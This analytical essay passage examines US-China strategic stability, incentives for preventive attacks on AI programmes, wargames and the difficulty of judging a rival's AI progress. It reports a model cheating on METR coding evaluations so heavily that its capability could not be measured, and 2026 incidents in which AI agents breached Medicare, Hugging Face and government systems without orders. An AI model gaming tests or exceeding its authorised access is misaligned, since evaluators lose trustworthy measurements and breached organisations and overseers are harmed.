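Suppose a later crisis begins when Chinese coastguard ships stop cargo vessels bound for Taiwan. Washington releases the interceptors and flies the first of them to the island. American officials see no threat to strategic stability. The interceptors cannot reach a Chinese missile silo or protect an American city from retaliation, so they give neither country a reason to use nuclear weapons. They may make the crisis safer, because they reduce what China could gain from a surprise missile attack on Taiwan.

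Beijing sees the delivery as an attack on strategic stability. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, says in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the Taiwan question "bears directly on strategic stability". Chinese officials believe that Washington promised respect and has now, in the middle of a confrontation, armed what they regard as a breakaway province. Each planeload of interceptors also makes a later attack harder, which gives them more reason to attack this week than to wait until next year.

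China answers by suspending talks between the two armed forces. Chinese officials consider this a mild penalty, but American officials see a government cutting its lines of communication during a crisis, as it might before an attack, and they put more bombers on alert. Chinese missile units then leave their bases so that the bombers cannot destroy them there. Some of their launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. If Cunningham and Fravel are right, Chinese officers may be so sure that the war will stay conventional that they see no urgent need to say which launchers carry nuclear warheads. The Americans cannot tell, and they worry more than the Chinese that a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident.

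Much of this quarrel would happen under any definition. A Chinese government that defined strategic stability as Schelling did would still claim Taiwan and resent the interceptors. The different definitions matter most when China suspends the talks. If stability means that no one is tempted to strike first, rivals most need to talk during a crisis. But a government that takes stability to mean a respectful relationship may see talks as a benefit of that relationship and withdraw them when the other side misbehaves.

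China has broken off talks with the United States before. In August 2022 it cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it ended talks with Washington on reducing nuclear risks, citing arms sales to Taiwan. These precedents give the US government less reason to treat another suspension as a sign of war. But it could not rule out an attack, because a government preparing for one might also stop talking.

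### The case that practice is converging

China and the United States may be growing more alike in what they do, regardless of what they say. China is building a force familiar to American strategists, with large numbers of silos and an early-warning system, and it makes the same case against missile defence that Americans once made. Officers from both countries also discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times (2026).

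On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". The text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It uses "strategic stability" in connection with nuclear weapons, as Americans do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* had already called both sides' acceptance of the May phrase "notable and promising", while warning against overreacting to it.

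American practice has moved toward the Chinese view as well. President Trump has made an arms sale to Taiwan depend on China. Even if he calls the sale a bargaining chip, he is treating restraint over the island as part of a stable relationship. According to Xinhua, he also said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

This is a reasonable case, but most of the evidence for it consists of recent steps that could easily be reversed. China joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in declaring in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won, but it broke off the nuclear risk talks two and a half years later. It still resists three-way arms control. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes such negotiations as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller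 than those of the United States and Russia. Ma thinks the new arrangement depends on the two leaders' personal dealings and on both staying strong at home. American concessions on Taiwan may also do harm. Semafor's *The US and China's delicate, new equilibrium* quotes Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, who expects Trump's sympathy for Xi's position to embolden Beijing to put more pressure on the island, raising the risk of a confrontation.

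The convergence in weapons is the hardest part to reverse, and it may not be reassuring. For decades China is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so its leaders could not have launched most of their force within minutes of a false alarm. They saw no need to launch that quickly, because they expected enough of the force to survive an attack. If they come to rely on silos and early warning, they will have to decide as quickly as American and Russian leaders do, and Chinese officers will need to judge alarms like the one Petrov faced in 1983.

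## Whether each side believes that the first to advanced AI wins

A government has a motive to launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme only if it expects that programme to bring a large, fast and lasting shift in power. American and Chinese leaders could disagree about whether advanced AI would bring such a shift, even if they agreed about every nuclear question, because nobody has built the technology yet.

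### What a government would weigh before attacking

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether AGI could tempt states into war. The version RAND published lists four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025).

One factor is the size, speed and duration of the shift in power that the government expects. The study found the danger greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for the first country. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. This is also why Mazarr, who expects many small steps, sees little reason to attack.

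Another variable is how well a preventive attack would work. If AGI requires enormous data centres, an attacker can target them, but if it depends mostly on better algorithms, the attacker would have to destroy knowledge that many people already share. The study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make an attack less useful.

A government would also consider the risks of acting against a rival. A missile strike on a nuclear power could bring ruinous retaliation. Untraceable sabotage is less risky, and a ban on chip exports is less risky still, so a worried government will probably try those first.

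The remaining variable is whether the government thinks conflict with this rival is inevitable. It may expect a war, or it may expect the rival to make unacceptable demands once stronger. American leaders would have little reason to fear a British AGI. The outlook is worse between Washington and Beijing. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes each side's views of the other's intentions as extremely negative.

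States do not always attack a weaker, hostile rival to stop it from getting a powerful weapon. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, when China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. They decided to let the test go ahead, partly because some of them expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power only modestly.

Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival gained lasting dominance and abused it. An attack would have a 30% chance of preventing this, but retaliation and the risk of a wider war would cause 20 units of harm on average. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the government thinks the disaster is more than 67% likely. A leader who is 80% sure that the rival's AI will bring dominance, and 80% sure that the rival would then abuse it, puts the disaster at 64% and holds back. If the leader is 90%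 sure of each, the estimate rises to 81% and the leader attacks. But if hardened data centres cut the attack's chance of success to 20%, even a leader who is certain of both gains nothing by attacking.

So a state would have to hold several strong beliefs at once to start a preventive war, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to resort to sabotage much more readily.

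Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns the second case, an attack by the country that is behind. But a government that has AGI no longer has to guess what it is worth, and its new capabilities may reduce its losses in an attack and make success more likely. If the United States got there first, it might therefore be more tempted to attack than China had been. This tendency may be weak, however, since the United States did not go to war to keep the nuclear monopoly it had from 1945 to 1949.

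### Acting now or waiting to learn more

Leaders do not know when AGI will arrive or what it will do. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race toward artificial general intelligence") concludes that this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

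In the same example, the leader who thinks the disaster 81% likely gains about 4 on average by attacking now. If he could instead wait a year and find out whether the danger was real, he would avoid a pointless attack in 19% of cases. If a later attack would work as well as an immediate one, waiting is worth about 8, so he should wait. But if the rival is moving its computers underground and a later attack would have less than about a 25% chance of success, he does better to attack now, even though he knows less.

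Uncertainty makes leaders more cautious if they think they have time, but quicker to act if they think their opportunity is closing. This is a problem for the advice to harden data centres, because the protection makes an attack less tempting once it is finished but may make one more tempting while it is being built.

Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials ought to know what advanced AI might do, but those most convinced of it may also be the most willing to attack. Not telling them would only postpone the problem, because a leader who learns about AGI in the last months before it arrives has less time to check whether the danger is real.

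### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the first country to reach AGI would have to deal with the rival's warheads. James Fearon, whose theory of commitment problems underlies much of the worry about preventive war, doubts that AGI could neutralise them. His essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues argues that AGI would allow neither a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against one. The attacker would have to carry out an immensely complicated operation that it had never tested under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, keep its command systems off outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

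Suppose AGI let an attacker destroy each of 200 missile launchers with 99% reliability. If each strike succeeds or fails independently, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and two launchers survive on average. By Waltz's reasoning, that is enough to deter an attack. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is more worried that AGI would let individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or undermine a society from within.

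The arithmetic is less reassuring if the failures are not independent. A single flaw in a command network could disable every launcher at once, and a new sensor could expose every submarine. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a thought experiment in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century, and the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. A century of research might still not make submarines easy to find, but Fearon's argument depends on the defender adapting in time, and a navy takes decades to replace its submarines.

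Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A disarming strike may be technically unrealistic, but a government that fears its rival will soon be capable of one may still attack. Kreps and colleagues include his account of three ways to prevent such an attack. A country can protect its AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer inducements such as transparency and shared technology. It is hard to threaten retaliation for a cyberattack or an assassination that nobody can trace.

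Most of these measures make an attack less attractive without changing the belief that motivates it. Leaving that belief unchanged matters because some fears about AGI are "self-induced", as David Frelinger says in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast with Mueller. The race is about expectations, which he thinks makes governments unpredictable and easy to misunderstand.

### What Americans say and spend

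American officials constantly say that the United States must win the AI race. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a critical opinion piece, interprets the White House's AI Action Plan as a strategy for a decisive race, in which the United States must accelerate as much as it can and deny China the technology. But a president who says that whoever wins AI wins may be talking about exports and jobs. The government's recent use of "superintelligence" for AI in general makes its statements even harder to interpret. Kreps and colleagues note that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND have described five separate AI races between the two countries.

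National-security leaders sound much less certain than slogans about winning the AI race would suggest. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures, and none was confident of predicting the future or knowing the best course. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information and that the problem was a "visceral belief gap".

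Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, said that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If he is right, AGI would shift power slowly, because even the country that invented it would have to retrain its officers and rebuild its forces around it. The people who agree to talk to an AI company about its technology are probably not the most sceptical in Washington, which makes their uncertainty more notable.

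Spending is also ambiguous evidence. American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, but they would do the same for any technology that promised large profits. The Defense Department's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 request was still only about 0.2% of the defence budget. A government convinced that the first to AGI would dominate the world would probably have spent more, unless it thought that private companies were already doing the job. Such a government also seems unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

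Judging by the American record, much of the government wants a lead in AI, and some officials and advisers believe that the first to reach advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. But policy as a whole does not yet seem to reflect that belief.

### What China says and does

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about using AI, and aimed for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. The Cipher Brief describes Chinese companies as competing on price and speed, with models that are good enough rather than the best. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

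Beijing allows Chinese companies to release their best models for anyone to download, including China's rivals. This is some evidence that Beijing doesn't expect the first country to reach AGI to rule the others, because a government that expected this probably wouldn't share its country's best work. The evidence is not strong, since the companies made these decisions, and a company that is behind has commercial reasons to be open. Alibaba gives its models away to sell cloud services, and DeepSeek does so to attract researchers.

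Chinese investment fits the emphasis on using AI. The Cipher Brief reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The robots mainly help spread AI through factories, but the electricity could power either factories or enormous training runs.

Chinese experts also seem to disagree more than American ones about how to reach superintelligence. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will scale up to it. If the doubters are wrong, China may be working on other designs while American companies pull ahead. However, China is short of chips, so it has good reason to study designs that need fewer of them even if it expects language models to succeed. Its spending on that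 research therefore isn't conclusive evidence that it doubts language models.

Not everyone shares this scepticism. DeepSeek says its aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025. The scepticism also might not last. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely and to be good at espionage, so Chinese leaders would probably find out if American systems began to improve very quickly.

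By the end of 2026 Chinese leaders were speaking more about the dangers of AI. In Shenzhen, for example, Xi called for human control of the technology. A writer for Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that "No major power wants to fall behind" in AI, but adds that no country can manage its most serious risks alone. Neither statement implies that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, and both are compatible with the belief that AI is an important industry that could cause terrible accidents.

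The public record may also be misleading. If Chinese leaders believed that the first to AGI would win, they would have reason to keep quiet, because saying so would encourage Washington to tighten its chip controls. The available evidence suggests that Beijing is not pursuing AGI as a single decisive prize, but it is weaker evidence of what a few top leaders privately expect.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

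Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of a race can help create one. He and others wrote a paper tracing how American companies have used the threat from China, and one of his co-authors based an article in Transformer largely on it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, he published the MAIM proposal with Hendrycks and Schmidt. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

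Such talk could become self-fulfilling. A company warns of a Chinese race to AGI, perhaps because it wants military contracts or lighter regulation. The government responds with export controls and speeches about dominance. Chinese officials conclude that the United States means to hold China back, and give more support to their own AGI projects. The American company then cites those projects as proof that it was right. This is Jervis's spiral, sped up by a party with a stake in it, much as a third party can provoke a conflict in Baliga and Sjöström's later model.

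The article gives good evidence that companies benefit from the idea of a race, but less evidence that their lobbying has changed Chinese policy. Companies can profit from a warning that is true, and China's 2017 plan came before the lobbying that the article describes. China would have reasons to want advanced AI even if no American company had mentioned a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is most persuasive about what may happen next. If Beijing is not yet racing to AGI, American leaders who insist that it is are giving it a reason to start.

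### What people do when they play the race

Governments do not announce when they would attack, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. The best-known game, *Intelligence Rising*, began in 2018 as unstructured role play. Its designers added rules in 2019 at a five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and began testing an online version in 2020. Players take the parts of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes them sitting around a table of cards and dice and simulating the development of advanced AI.

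The designers based their findings on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years. Racing tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them, and cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. In one five-player game, an experienced player spent heavily as China on secret moves from the beginning. China had unlucky dice rolls in the first two rounds, but the spending still built up a powerful advantage in cyber operations.

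These results are a little more encouraging than Root's simplest model, in which sabotage is always each side's best choice. Players at a table talk to each other, remember favours and may dislike ruining the game for everyone. Axios saw the project as supporting fears that competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe AI. But the designers had to decide how dangerous fast development would be, so a disaster in the game partly reflects their assumptions.

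RAND designed the game *Breakwater* to study preventive attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game explores when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how beliefs about the path and timing of AI affect their willingness to take risks. The team had begun playing it by April 2026. RAND describes the early results as "initial observations and hypotheses", which later games can test. They can't yet be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

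RAND has run its "Day After AGI" exercises much more often. Girven reports 52 runs in about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders, and in the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, someone playing the US National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The link they found between belief in a first-mover advantage and support for a more aggressive response suggests that belief affects policy, since everyone had the same scenario. But people who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage.

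Games like these can reveal an unforeseen path to war, or show that sensible people could follow one through a series of reasonable steps, but they can't show how often real governments would do so. The players don't face the real consequences of a mistake, such as losing a city, and the organisers have to settle in advance some questions that experts dispute. In one informal exercise, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres removed much of the world's computing power, which critics of MAIM at RAND consider impossible. When an American playing China attacks to stop an American breakthrough, the attack is evidence of what Americans expect from Chinese leaders, and may be mirror-imaging that the game makes more convincing.

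### When only one side believes it

Agreements to hold back become fragile even if only one government expects AGI soon. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* and Abraham and colleagues both present models in which the threat of punishment for cheating weakens as AGI approaches. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain of 20, and the other side can impose a penalty of 3 a year until AGI arrives. A government that sees a 5% chance of AGI each year expects about 20 years of penalties, totaling 60, so it complies, but one that sees a 50% chance expects only two years, totaling 6, so it cheats.

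If the current evidence is a fair guide, belief in a decisive first-mover advantage is more common among American leaders than among Chinese ones. For a time, this is probably safer than a race in which both sides believe in it. A Chinese leader who sees a 20% chance that AI will bring dominance, and an 80% chance that the United States would abuse that dominance, puts the chance of disaster at 16%, far below the 67% at which an attack would be worthwhile in the earlier example.

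The danger is that Beijing might suddenly change its mind and decide that the first to advanced AI wins. For example, an American AI system that broke into several well-defended military networks might convince Chinese leaders within weeks. They would then have little time to check what else it could do, and might think they were about to lose their last chance to stop the American programme. Americans who hold that belief could also become the attackers. If the United States reached AGI first and China kept developing AI for ordinary economic reasons, Washington might see China's work as a threat to its monopoly.

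American leaders who assume Beijing shares their belief that the first to advanced AI wins will also expect Chinese sabotage. They may blame China for an accidental fire at a data centre and read Beijing's emphasis on factories and chatbots as a cover story. In the payoff tables for a first strike, the choice to attack depends on the estimate of the rival's intentions, so this mistake could be dangerous even if Beijing had no interest in American data centres.

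The opposite case may be worse. Suppose Chinese leaders came to believe that whoever built AGI first would win, while most US officials still thought of AI as a profitable industry. An American company would begin its largest training run yet for commercial reasons, and nobody in the US government would think to reassure Beijing. Chinese leaders would see the training run as a bid for dominance and might launch a cyberattack on the data centres to slow it down. US officials would see no obvious motive for the attack and would look for one they already understood, such as preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

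## Whether each side can tell what the other has built or done

A government may believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, but it still has little reason to attack until it thinks a rival is close. It has to judge this from abroad, while a few companies do most of the work in private. If an intruder breaks into its computers, it also has to work out who, if anyone, was behind it. In 2026, several such intruders turned out to be AI systems acting without anyone's orders.

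### Missing a breakthrough, or imagining one

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes two ways to misread a rival's programme. One is a false negative, where a state overlooks a real development. American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model design, leaving China to reach superintelligence unopposed. The other is a false positive, where a state sees a development that isn't there. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation.

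As with Schelling's warning systems, a government can usually lower its risk of missing a rival's breakthrough only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Arnold points out that leaders may fear a missed breakthrough more, because war could seem less bad than permanent domination. They would then act on weaker evidence. Each side can foresee this, so even if neither has made a breakthrough, each may want to attack before the other concludes that its rival is close to one.

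### What a rival can see

Physical things are the easiest to observe. Advanced chips pass through a few factories and many customs offices, and a large data centre needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Anyone can also test a published model, and American analysts can download many Chinese ones.

Algorithms are much harder to observe. Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much as chips, computing power and data centres. DeepSeek's developers said better algorithms were one reason their low-cost model succeeded in early 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. But Arnold quotes a judgement that American intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research on the company, so inattention may explain the surprise just as well as secrecy does.

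Outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released. Even the best intelligence about a government's hardware does not show how the government intends to use it, because the same chips can serve a cloud business or a bid for superintelligence. There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some spread over several sites.

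Delaney is more optimistic about China's ability to follow American progress, because American companies' security probably isn't good enough to keep Chinese spies out. If AI took months or years to go from automating its own research to giving one country a decisive advantage, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China unprepared, but Delaney thinks that would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

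Arnold agrees that American laboratories are easy targets and calls their security "shockingly lax". He thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to penetrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. If both writers are right, the United States is more likely than China to misjudge its rival. American leaders also seem more inclined to believe in a decisive first-mover advantage, so the United States may have both a stronger motive to attack and worse information.

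Weak security helps rivals see what a laboratory is doing, and Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to succeed should therefore avoid the highest level of protection. But a spy who can measure a model may also be able to steal it, and a government that catches him can't be sure whether he came to measure it or steal it. A leading country might also spread false reports that it was behind, to avoid sabotage. If its rival discovered the deception, the rival would find truthful reassurances harder to believe.

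### Reading capability from inside

Developers and the outside testers they invite can also struggle to tell what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

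GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so its score depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

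The lowest estimate is a long working day and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If time horizons doubled every four months, going from the lowest to the highest would take about a year and a half. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

METR had OpenAI's cooperation and could read the model's private reasoning. A foreign intelligence service would probably have less access, and a spy might obtain only one of the three numbers. Delaney adds that even a government with accurate intelligence about a model would face the harder problem of predicting how an unprecedented technology will affect the balance of power.

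But METR still concluded, from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. The second conclusion would matter most to a rival that planned to sabotage a project once its model could fully automate AI research. A rough estimate is enough when a model is well short of that threshold, but it becomes less useful as models approach it.

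A rival government might not accept METR's evaluation, and Chinese officials would have more reason than most readers to doubt it. Some of the scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What one warning sign is worth

Suppose a government watches for a single sign that a rival is pulling decisively ahead, such as a laboratory that stops publishing while its electricity use doubles. The sign appears in 80% of real breakaways and 10% of ordinary programmes. Before looking for it, the government puts the chance of a breakaway at 5%. Among 1,000 programmes, it would expect this:

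| | Sign appears | Sign does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| 50 breakaways | 40 | 10 |
| 950 ordinary programmes | 95 | 855 |

The sign appears 135 times, but only 40 of those cases are real breakaways. Seeing it therefore raises the estimated chance of a breakaway from 5% to about 30%. In the earlier example of preventive war, an attack was worthwhile once the government thought its rival's rise was more than 25% likely, so it would attack here, even though about seven in ten alarms are false. It would also miss ten of the 50 breakaways. It would make both mistakes even though its analysts know exactly how reliable the sign is and calculate correctly.

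The starting estimate also matters, as it did with Petrov's alarm. A government that started at 3% would raise its estimate only to 20% and hold back, so two governments could look at the same satellite photograph and make opposite decisions. The losses from war matter just as much. Doubling them in the example, from 1 unit to 2, raises the threshold to 50%, and one alarm of this quality would not be enough to reach it.

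Checking for a second sign would help a great deal if that sign were equally reliable and independent of the first. If it also appeared, the estimate would rise to 77%, and if it did not, the estimate would fall to about 9%. Arnold wants governments to monitor talent and energy as well as chips and algorithms, and this monitoring could provide such checks. But two reports based on the same chip shipment count as only one sign, and a long list of signs will always produce some false alarms, as the KGB's list for RYAN did. Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might leave too little time for checking.

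### Intrusions that nobody ordered

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, often without a person approving each one. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

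OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that the responsible agency used for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal. According to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), he objected to the delay and said investigators would examine why government systems had not detected the agent. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records.

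In another intrusion, the victim noticed first. On 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026) by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of the company's network and that the company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during an internal test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the two companies' first accounts differed materially, even though neither had an obvious reason to treat the other as an enemy.

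OpenAI told dozens of organisations that its agents might have affected their websites. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI's review will take months and that AI companies have mostly not known in real time what their agents were doing. *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, a security vendor's blog post by Simonnet, says that Anthropic and Meta also did not detect their own incidents when they happened. A review of 141,000 test runs and a notice from a testing partner later revealed the incidents.

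### Accident or attack

Also in July, a four-day AI-run operation compromised at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. AI Central's *Agents Attack* discusses this operation, suspected to be the work of Chinese-linked hackers, alongside the American companies' accidents. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but named no source. Dream, an Israeli security company that analysed it, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Like Hugging Face, Taiwan at first did not know who was behind the AI agent it had found in its systems.

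A company that runs an AI model may be able to identify attackers who use it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-linked group had used its Claude model for espionage. If attackers download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer may have no record of what they did. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal uses of them. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, describes a hypothetical theft of defence data in which investigators can't tell whether a state, a proxy or a criminal gang was responsible. Some officials in the scenario see the theft as preparation for a wider confrontation, while others warn against hitting the wrong enemy.

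Suppose Chinese investigators find an AI agent inside a Chinese AI laboratory and correctly trace it to an American company. Even if American officials truthfully say that a test went wrong, Chinese officials might still suspect the US government, because American AI companies increasingly work with it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology in classified systems. In June, news reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, use its Mythos model for offensive operations.

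A presidential memorandum in August also ordered a programme to let private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The programme excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, but companies may target a group if American intelligence agencies cannot clearly show that it is connected to a government. Beijing might therefore doubt that an American company's agent was acting without Washington's approval. If Chinese leaders had heard of MAIM, an intrusion into an AI laboratory would also look like the covert sabotage proposed under MAIM.

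Some evidence could help distinguish an accident from an attack. The agent in Australia was trying to answer a question about medical spending, and OpenAI found no sign that it had established continuing access, which a spy would be more likely to want. But a state can make an operation look like an accident, and each real accident makes that excuse more believable. The company's records might show which it was, but only if the victim can examine them and trusts that they are complete. If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, officials are left with their existing suspicions.

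An admission is more convincing if it comes before the victim discovers the intrusion. OpenAI could not have warned Australia before it knew of the breach, but it waited another four weeks after recording it. The email came 83 days after the breach, more than six times the length of the Cuban missile crisis. Australia, an American ally, responded with complaints to the company, a task force and plans for new legislation, but a rival might interpret the same silence as concealment.

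These incidents do not show that AI accidents are likely to start a war, because they did little lasting damage and governments already live with constant intrusions. Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025. When Lee discussed the previous year's figure of 2.4 million with officials and business people there, nobody seemed alarmed. A mistaken accusation is much more dangerous if an agent damages something important, or if the two countries are already close to war. Just Security's main concern is agents that a government has deliberately sent against real targets. If they went beyond their orders, the victim would correctly identify the sender but could misjudge its intentions.

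### How monitoring could become good enough

Outsiders can already detect some of what AI agents do. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used public web records to find failed hacking attempts by AI agents against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. They found no case in those records of an agent obtaining non-public information. Intelligence agencies have more data and could probably find more.

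Identifying the owner is harder. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* ("OpenAI's AI agents attacked the US Education Department's website") reports that researchers could not clearly link some of the activity to OpenAI. Attributing an operation run by people can also take years. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by a Chinese contractor group that had been active since May 2018, though American officials may have identified the group long before they acted publicly.

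Common records could make accidents easier to recognise. On 16 October, three US government agencies published voluntary practices that separate "control incidents", in which an agent significantly exceeds its limits without being instructed to, from actions directed by an adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries also need a shared report format covering the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. It cites British government tests in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, though investigators found no resulting harm. In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared system for tracking such agents.

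If China kept similar records, the US-China channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 could carry more than denials. A company could give the other government details for that government's investigators to compare with their own evidence. This would work best for real accidents. A government could still use false records to disguise an attack, but it would risk exposure if the records did not match what the victim had found.

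Monitoring of AI development does not have to be perfect either. Arnold thinks MAIM could work if governments tracked more kinds of progress and set clearer thresholds for action. In the earlier example, suppose better monitoring cut the share of ordinary programmes that show the warning sign from 10% to 1%. False alarms among 1,000 programmes would fall from 95 to about ten, and an alarm would be right about 80% of the time. The government would make far fewer mistaken attacks, but it might also be more willing to attack when the sign appeared. Supporters of MAIM would consider that a benefit if the threat of sabotage then deterred a real breakaway.

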